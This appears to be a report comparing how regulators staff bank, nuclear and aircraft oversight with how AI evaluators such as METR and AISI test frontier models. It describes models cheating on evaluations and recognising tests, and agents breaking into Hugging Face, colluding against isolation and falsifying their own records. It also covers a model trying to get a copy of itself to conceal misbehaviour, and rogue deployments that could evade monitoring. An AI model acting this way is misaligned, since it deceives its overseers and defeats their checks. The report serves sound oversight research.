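| Largest US banks | About 40 from the main federal regulator around 2014, plus 15 to 40 from the New York Fed | Assess risk management, rate the bank, order corrections | Daily controls, to the bank; the audit of its accounts, to private accountants |
| US nuclear plants | At least two resident inspectors per site, plus visiting specialists | Watch operations and tests, inspect samples of equipment and records | Quality assurance and the logging of faults, to the operator |
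| US aircraft certification | A few dozen for Boeing at the time of the 737 MAX | Set requirements, review selected features, oversee the manufacturer's delegates | Much of the testing and approval, to authorised employees of the manufacturer |
| Large online platforms in the EU | Two or three per service, from recruitment in 2024 | Demand information, investigate, impose fines | Risk assessments, to the platform; yearly audits, to firms that it pays |

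The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. It had 3,138 employees in 2025, 66% of them examiners, according to the annual report in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026). That is about 2,070 examiners for 1,010 institutions, or about two per institution, but the average means little because 695 are banks with assets below $1 billion. The OCC's *Large and Global Financial Institution List* describes a continuous on-site presence at institutions with assets above $500 billion and at those with a foreign parent.

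The number of examiners at each of those banks can only be estimated from older figures. Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision* put the large-bank programme at about 620 examiners in 2014, and the programme covered 15 lenders in 2010, according to HousingWire's *OCC changes large bank supervision team*. That is about 40 examiners per bank if the number of lenders changed little between those years. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also had supervisors at the banks. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes a press report from the same period that gives 15 to 40 supervisors for each of the largest bank holding companies, roughly double the number before the financial crisis. One very large bank might therefore have had 55 to 80 supervisors from the two agencies.

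These banks serve about as many Americans as a popular chatbot does. Most American families use at least one bank that the OCC supervises, but the agency stations examiners according to a bank's assets and ownership, not its number of customers.

Staffing also depends on politics. The OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* shows 3,090 full-time-equivalent staff for supervision in the 2025 financial year and an estimated 2,455 in 2026, a fall of 21%. The agency's first stated priority is to reduce the regulatory burden on banks. Banking Dive reports that the Federal Reserve plans to cut its supervision and regulation division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026. American banks did not become that much easier to supervise in a year, so neither the old staffing levels nor the new ones can be a measure of how many people the work requires.

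The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant site, where the operator employs several hundred people. The inspectors can enter most areas without notice, and specialists visit to examine subjects such as fire protection. So few resident inspectors can oversee a site because the law requires the operator to record and correct its own faults and to open its records to inspectors. The plant also changes slowly, so what an inspector learns one year is still useful the next.

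The EU's Digital Services Act is the only regime in this comparison that bases duties on user numbers. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, which supervises these services, named the first 19 in April 2023. In 2024 it advertised for 40 specialists and 10 assistants to enforce the law, and Stein and colleagues treated those 50 positions as the total staff required. They guessed that only about a fifth were technical staff, compared with 70% to 90% in aviation and medical devices.

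The law also uses user numbers to divide the cost of supervision among the platforms. But it doesn't set a number of inspectors per million users, and a service with 46 million users has the same basic duties as one with 400 million. The Commission's team can be small because each platform must pay an independent firm to audit it every year. According to NTIA, a US government agency, respondents to the Commission's consultation worried that few organizations are both independent and competent enough to do these audits. So using outside auditors means the Commission needs fewer staff, but the system as a whole still needs as many skilled people.

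### Examiners on site who missed the loss

In 2012, traders in JPMorgan's London office lost at least $6.2 billion on derivatives whose value depended on the credit of large companies. The OCC, a US bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at the bank, more than ten times as many people as METR has at Anthropic. The examiners had legal powers to demand documents and order changes.

In March 2013, a US Senate subcommittee reported that JPMorgan had built up the portfolio without properly explaining it to the OCC, and had left information about the office's performance out of routine reports. The office broke the bank's own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The OCC received reports showing some of those breaches, but its examiners didn't investigate them and were slow to ask why other information had stopped arriving.

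One specialist who understood the portfolio and followed up the first breaches would probably have helped more than adding 20 generalists to the 65 people already there, though a larger team might have included someone with time to read those reports. The examiners also depended on the bank's own summaries. Direct access to the trading records would have made the missing information harder to conceal, though an examiner would still have had to check them.

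Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, may be a similar case. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says examiners overlooked or played down the risks from interest rates and deposit withdrawals because of an ever-expanding range of unfocused activities. Bowman is cutting the Fed's supervision staff, so she has a reason to prefer an explanation other than a shortage of examiners. Her account is still plausible, because a team that has to cover a long list of subjects may spend little time on the one that matters, and adding people doesn't help if each new person comes with more subjects to cover.

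### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees carry out certification work on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw well over a thousand Boeing employees with this authority. These delegates knew the aircraft better than any outsider could, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases the flight-control software MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The final report of the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, long enough for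 the result to be catastrophic. Several of the delegates knew about this test but didn't tell the FAA.

The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts after Boeing objected. Those experts had the skill and access to find a problem, but lacked the authority to make their findings binding. Hiring more of them wouldn't have changed the outcome if managers could still overrule them.

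The shortage of people was more of a problem in the FAA's oversight of Boeing than at JPMorgan. A few dozen officials couldn't check the work of a thousand delegates in detail, so they had to choose what to examine, and they chose with incomplete information about the MCAS software. More FAA engineers might have examined the software themselves. By delegating, the FAA got plenty of labour but depended on Boeing for the facts it most needed. Evaluators who design a sample of private conversations and let a developer's staff run it would face the same risk, though they could reduce it by repeating part of the work themselves.

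### How well the comparison fits AI

Regulators can do more with each inspector than a voluntary evaluator can. In the 2025 financial year the OCC took 25 formal enforcement actions against banks, including two fines that totalled $450 million, and issued 40 orders that removed or barred individuals. A bank that gives an examiner an evasive answer risks enforcement action. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and if an answer is evasive the team can ask again or report the evasion publicly. Six evaluators without legal powers are likely to learn less than six equally skilled bank examiners, at least when the company doesn't want to help.

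Settled standards also save regulators a lot of work. OCC examiners rate every bank from 1 to 5 using a system that covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. New examiners can learn the system, and their supervisors can compare ratings across banks. AI evaluators often have to invent a test, show that it measures the danger and then run it. In 2024, Stein and colleagues found that a European standards committee was still discussing 12 separate requests for AI standards. Without settled standards, an AI evaluator needs senior researchers for work that an established regulator could give to a trained examiner.

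An aircraft design takes years to certify and may stay in service for decades, whereas an AI developer can replace its main model within months. If a full audit takes six months, it may finish just as the model goes out of use. AI evaluators therefore need either a larger team or a permanent one, like resident inspectors, that updates its findings with each release.

Some differences reduce the number of people needed. AI developers are small compared with the banks and manufacturers discussed here, and nearly all of their work leaves digital records that software can search. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or 4,000 for each OCC examiner on site. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, or fewer than 900 for each member of the METR team. Relative to the number of employees, METR has more than four times as many people on site as the OCC had, although OCC examiners had to cover the whole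 bank and the six METR researchers cover a narrower set of risks. The number of employees is probably no better a basis for staffing than revenue, but the comparison does show that a team of six inside an AI developer is not absurdly small by the standards of bank supervision.

Examiners stationed permanently at one bank understand it better over time, but they may also increasingly see things as its managers do. This risk is relevant to embedded evaluators because Anthropic has itself compared them with bank examiners. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines regulatory capture as a regulator acting in the interest of the industry instead of the public, and notes that some analyses name it as a possible cause of the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

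The OCC began placing resident examiners in large banks in the 1990s to watch management closely. A review it commissioned in 2013 suggested moving them out, partly so that examiners from different banks could sit together and compare what they saw, according to American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*. The agency then planned to leave a few people in each bank and move the rest to regional teams, but it dropped the plan after a change of leadership, according to Financial Advisor's *Plan to stop banks from seducing regulators dies under Trump*. The New York Fed planned to bring most of its roughly 200 in-house examiners back to its own offices, but had moved only a few by the time of that article.

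Both agencies had hundreds of large-bank examiners to reassign. An evaluator with about 35 staff is much less able to rotate people between developers, since each newcomer needs time to learn a company's systems before finding anything useful. If METR replaced half of its Anthropic team every year, with newcomers overlapping their predecessors for two months, it would need the equivalent of half an extra full-time employee. It would be harder to find three more people a year who have the necessary skills and are acceptable to Anthropic.

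## Tests from outside the company: what limits a small team

Testing a model over the internet is easier to arrange than placing people inside the company that made it. The evaluator's staff stay in their own office and can turn to another developer's model the next month. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models since March 2023, twelve of them done in partnership with the developer. Nine appeared in 2025 and two in 2026. METR also published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, up from one the year before, so it may have been busy with other work.

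### The steps of an evaluation

A pre-release evaluation begins with an agreement in which the developer decides which version of the model the evaluator may test, for how long, and what the evaluator may publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies supply the access and the tokens, the units of text they use to measure a model's use. Because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side", as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

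Preparing the tasks probably takes the most labour, and evaluators do most of it before the model arrives. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote before taking that name in February 2025, describes the process. Staff first work out how a model could contribute to a particular harm, then write tasks to match. Experts write the marking schemes for open-ended questions, and other models apply them after people have checked the automatic marks against their own. Some tasks are also expensive. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one popular hacking test would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

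Evaluators then have to get the model to perform at its best, which they call elicitation. They try different prompts and settings, give the model software tools, train it further on similar tasks, or bypass its safeguards. If they skip this, a low score may only mean that they set the model up badly. AISI tunes its setup on separate tasks from the ones it scores, since tuning on the scored tasks would make the model look more capable than it is. AISI thought it still needed much more work before it could claim to draw out everything a determined attacker could.

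Software does most of the work of running the tests, giving the model each task, often several times. People then read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, to learn whether it failed because it lacked the ability, refused, met a broken tool or held back on purpose. They also check whether it succeeded without cheating. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

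After writing up its results, the evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to publish them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what a similar review had removed from an earlier report: details of the written assurances METR had asked for, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

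| Step | What it mainly uses | Would more staff speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree access | Calendar time | Hardly, since the developer sets the pace |
| Prepare tasks | People and money, in advance | Yes |
| Get the model to perform at its best | Skilled people, computing power | Partly |
| Run the tests | Computing power, calendar time | No, if the developer limits the connection |
| Read transcripts | People | Yes |
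| Check for cheating | People | Yes, but they still need a rule for scoring it |
| Write up | People | A little |
| Clear publication | Calendar time | No |

METR doesn't report the team size or duration for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and AISI's account of its methods gives durations but not headcounts, so an outsider can't calculate person-weeks for either. The closest thing to a published figure is still the worksheet that Stein and colleagues collected, which contains practitioners' estimates, not counts of real teams.

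### Days or weeks

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys how long developers let outsiders test a model before release. The time ranges from none to more than 20 business days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

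AISI's own schedule shows how short that is. It planned three tiers of testing:

- light, automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and the report;
- standard tests, with some manual work and expert attacks, which take one to two weeks;
- elevated tests, with full expert attacks and sometimes experiments on how much the model helps people, which take several weeks.

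Less than a week is enough time to run the light tests but might not be enough to check and report the results. AISI called tiered testing its ideal, and it had not settled whether the light tests catch everything that should trigger the heavier ones. If a light test misses a danger, nobody runs the heavier test that would have found it.

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build software around the model or rerun tests that failed. The comparison between shorter and longer evaluations assumes the same number of staff, so more time always means more hours of expert work. The comparison therefore can't show whether a bigger team could make up for having less time.

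A larger team could clearly finish some steps faster. Eight people can read in a week what two people read in a month. But an evaluator who finds a broken task has to repair it, run it again and read the new transcripts, in that order, and the second run has to happen before access ends.

Limited access to the model may slow an evaluation more than a small staff does. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, and that researchers often share one connection with other testers under a usage cap. Suppose an evaluator plans 600 runs of 10 million tokens each, and its share of the connection is 400,000 tokens a minute. The runs will take 250 hours, or more than ten days, which uses up most of a two-week window and leaves too little time to repeat them. The developer could halve that time by doubling the cap, but hiring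 more people wouldn't reduce it.

Developers can also make a short window more useful by sharing the raw scores behind the model's choice of words, which let evaluators get an equally precise result from fewer samples. Handing over a mass of documents helps less, because evaluators with only a few days won't have time to read them. During a long window, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version it releases differs from the one the evaluators tested.

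Evaluators without early access have to test the released product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough results. They can take as long as they like, but the public is already exposed to any danger they find.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR had better access for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol than many outside testers get. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about its safety practices. METR still couldn't produce a capability figure that it trusted.

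METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and looked at how the models' success rate fell as the human time rose. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people two hours, and does better on shorter ones and worse on longer ones, its horizon is two hours.

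GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden material that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how it scores such attempts.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
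|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

A made-up example shows why the figures come out in that order. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the longest tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 60%, but it rests on only five attempts. By discarding cheating attempts, METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for the middle figure runs from under two working days to almost seven working years.

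The suite was also too easy. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes it as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours is therefore a projection well past the longest task in the suite. Lee (2026) had already warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's famous chart of these time horizons might soon be obsolete.

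METR didn't consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment may well be right, because full automation is a very high bar, but METR's own tests provided little of the evidence for it.

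### What more staff could repair

A larger team could write longer tasks. If METR wanted 20 new tasks of 40 hours each and had three experts attempt every one, the attempts would take 2,400 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work. At 270 hours a task, they would take 16,200 hours, or nearly ten person-years. Neither total includes writing and debugging the tasks. Contractors could do much of this work, so money limits METR as much as headcount does. But each expert would need about seven weeks of full-time work to finish one 270-hour task, and the next model might be released before they finished.

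Evaluators can save most of that labour by estimating human effort, which is far cheaper than paying people to repeat the work. METR (2026) estimated the cost of human labour in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, at very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Two interviews and one AI model's estimates are weak evidence for such a figure.

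Extra readers would also catch more of the cheating. At half an hour per transcript, 600 transcripts take 300 hours, which is about eight weeks for one person or one week for eight. Colleagues could close the loopholes that allowed the cheating. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions affects how much a model cheats, so rewriting them might help. All of these repairs require another run, so the evaluator would have to wait for the connection again.

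More readers can't settle how to score the cheating they find. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR published all three figures, which seems the most honest choice given those data.

A model is harder to evaluate if it recognises that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were so visible and that OpenAI had reported them. If a later model showed far fewer, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them. METR believes traditional pre-release tests cannot distinguish a model that has improved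 from one that hides its faults better, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A team of sixty with the same access to the model would have the same problem.

A larger team would not have had more freedom to publish either. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its post only for confidential material, and says this review did not change its conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

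Pre-release testing may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would do harm earlier, during training or the developer's own tests. Axios quoted him a week after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Testing during training would address this, but evaluators would need earlier access, and more staff to examine several versions of each model instead of one.

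### Opus 5.5: fewer tasks, harder to score

In September METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR tested the model over 10 business days, half the period in the EU code, using five tasks that included a version of the NanoGPT contest with a restricted budget and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments.

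METR found moderate gains over the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 and no sudden leap, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*. On long tasks, it also saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Ten days of testing on five tasks seem enough for a conclusion that broad, because a model close to replacing a research staff should have done clearly better unless it was deliberately underperforming.

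In this evaluation, METR didn't assess whether the model had hidden or harmful aims, or try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that external testing was consistent with Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing the company's researchers. That description is fair, but it isn't an outside check on whether Anthropic applied its policy correctly. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR signed off on the final text. In October, METR examined the pace of research again, this time from inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

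By November METR had rebuilt its public measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models already on the market, so they didn't depend on a pre-release window. The post lists eleven contributors, equal to almost a third of METR's August staff, though some may have worked on it only part-time. It covers more than one model and a good deal of new methodology, so eleven is not the size of a typical evaluation team.

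The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as tasks without a single right answer. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The same summary describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can apparently pass without being judged useful.

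Software can score a coding task thousands of times with almost no human labour. When a model is asked to design an evaluation, an expert has to read the design and judge its quality, and careful evaluators will want a second expert to check whether the two agree. As models master the tasks that software can score, each result will need more expert time. This is probably the best argument for larger teams at outside evaluators, and it doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

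### What 122 runs can establish

A small number of tests can still settle some questions. In AISI's runs of July 2026, an AI agent took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts, about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. The test conditions differed from ordinary use, so the figure doesn't predict how often the public will see such behaviour. But the runs are enough to show that, under those conditions, the behaviour was not a fluke and its rate was probably above 1 in 25. If none of the 122 attempts had included such an action, the 3/p rule would have excluded only rates above about 2.5%.

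Comparing two models takes many more runs. Suppose a developer claims that its next model does this half as often, in 4% of runs. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real improvement of that size, an evaluator would need about 550 runs of each model. The extra runs mostly require computing power, but at half an hour per transcript, one person would need about 15 weeks to read all 1,100, compared with less than two weeks for the original 122.

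These figures depend on every run being independent. If the 122 runs repeated only a few scenarios, the true interval would be wider. In that case, a few new scenarios would be more informative than several hundred repeats of the old ones, and AISI would need people to write them.

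## Short investigations inside companies by a few people

An outside tester can measure how a model behaves in a test, but only the developer has records of what the model did on the developer's own computers. Since 2025, METR has examined such records in several engagements, sometimes at the company's offices and sometimes through documents and written answers. The teams METR describes were small, and no engagement with published dates lasted longer than about three months.

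### Three researchers and 70,000 messages

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done and why. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods in unusual detail. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits in August, making six days in total.

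The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, its planned fixes, and how training had produced the behaviour. The day before the agreement, METR had proposed a fuller kind of investigation that would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that this could take weeks or months.

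OpenAI gave the team a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning. It also provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The team could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems or question the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers as well.

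The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, or about seven seconds per item if they do nothing else. The transcripts would have taken far longer to read, because many ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The team couldn't have finished three transcripts of that length. Reading all 1,300 at that length would take 65,000 hours, or about 39 years for one person working 1,650 hours a year.

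The researchers therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and pick out the passages that seemed most important. They read many of the messages themselves, along with excerpts the model had selected and a few chosen at random. They estimate that they used $400,000 of computing credits, or about $2,800 for each of the 144 hours. OpenAI also raised their usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, that cut a single pass through all of them from more than an hour and a half to about ten minutes.

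The automated readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At two minutes a page, reading a thousand pages takes 33 hours, nearly a quarter of the team's time on site. The researchers didn't have time to take in much of the output from three of the twelve searches. They also caught the automated readers making serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The automated readers tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

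The team still found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, which led them to look for ways to cheat. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

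Some of these findings are more certain than others. If the automated count of attackers was wrong by 10%, the true number would be 630 or 770, and the conclusion would be the same. The agents' motives are harder to judge from excerpts that another model selected. The negative findings are the least certain. The automated search found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human and none that did, but the second finding would be false if the search missed a single warning.

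A larger team could have read more of the analysis and checked more of it by hand. But more people would not have made the first visit successful, because the full set of messages arrived late on the final day. The researchers wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI allowed METR to describe the general scope and terms of the work, and could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but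 it stands by its conclusions.

### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission, and whether the developer could stop it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its models were improving. The assessment covered four weeks from mid-February, and METR published the results in May.

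METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on METR's own tests and on information from the companies. METR tested models on four of its own benchmarks and two others, and gave them eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also measured how well models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading that reasoning can be. METR relied on the companies for descriptions of their monitoring systems, private reports of incidents, details of how the models were built, and statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

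METR had to take those last statements largely on trust, and one of its main findings depends on them. It judged that monitoring was likely to work because the models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and a monitor could read it. That reasoning would be much less informative if training had taught a model to make it look innocent. METR's experiments offer some protection against this possibility, but only the developers know what they trained for.

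The evidence about Anthropic's monitoring was more direct, because one person from METR had spent three weeks testing part of it and found real weaknesses. The two testers at OpenAI later found real weaknesses there too.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. METR based this assurance partly on the models' poor performance at strategy and stealth. It expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in 2026.

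The companies had less control over publication than OpenAI had over the Hugging Face report. They could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, but they could not block the public report. METR showed them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

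Any company could also leave the project silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. A developer with alarming records would have had the strongest reason to withdraw, and its absence would make the industry look safer than it is. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

METR didn't state how many people worked on the project in its summary or its progress report. The effort must have been considerable, since METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, a law firm that helped negotiate the agreements.

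### Reviewing the developer's own argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports take less work from the outside evaluator, because Anthropic gathers most of the evidence. Anthropic writes an argument that the risk from its models is low, and METR looks for errors and gaps. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Four people wrote the report, and two others at Anthropic reviewed it before METR published its own assessment.

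METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took a small team ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October, though METR doesn't say how many hours the team spent. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that it had not trained the model to hide relevant abilities. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

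That correction came from one follow-up question, and tests of the finished model could easily have missed the problem. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* later gave METR similar statements about how they had trained their models' reasoning, and those statements could also be honest mistakes.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication and made no changes. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published review listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had made improvements in response, so the published list understates how much the reviewers found.

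In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined the same kind of argument for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared an unredacted version of the risk report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections: the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and the main evidence for the limits of its abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's staff. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

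METR dropped some of its other objections after Anthropic privately gave it more information. Readers can't see that information, so they have to trust METR's judgment on those points. In one case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught.

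The staff survey was central to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which METR worked on from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five had first given some other answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic's correspondence with METR showed that one of them had never directly answered the question, so METR called the summary inaccurate.

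A few careful readers can find this kind of fault quickly. They need the questionnaire, the answers and some experience with surveys, but no access to the model. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests supported it and months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating research.

Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but it had a general right to veto publication. It also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if the result never appeared. METR says it wants companies to have only a right to redact in future.

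Reviewers of a written argument can also spot a missing step. In March, METR pointed out that Anthropic's case about sabotage at other AI companies depended on the unlisted assumption that none of them used Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. A missing fact is much harder to notice. If an engineer saw alarming behaviour and nobody mentioned it while the report was being written, the argument could still read well.

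The team's range of expertise also matters. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered three threats in 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post. METR reviewed the section on misaligned models in October and the one on automated research in November. METR's list of reviews doesn't include the third threat, chemical and biological weapons. METR had said in May that it lacked expertise in that field, so a full review would need at least one other kind of specialist.

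### The problem of completeness

Visitors can check a record's contents more easily than they can confirm that the company has shown them every record. The Hugging Face investigation illustrates this difficulty well because the team found a way to measure how much it hadn't seen.

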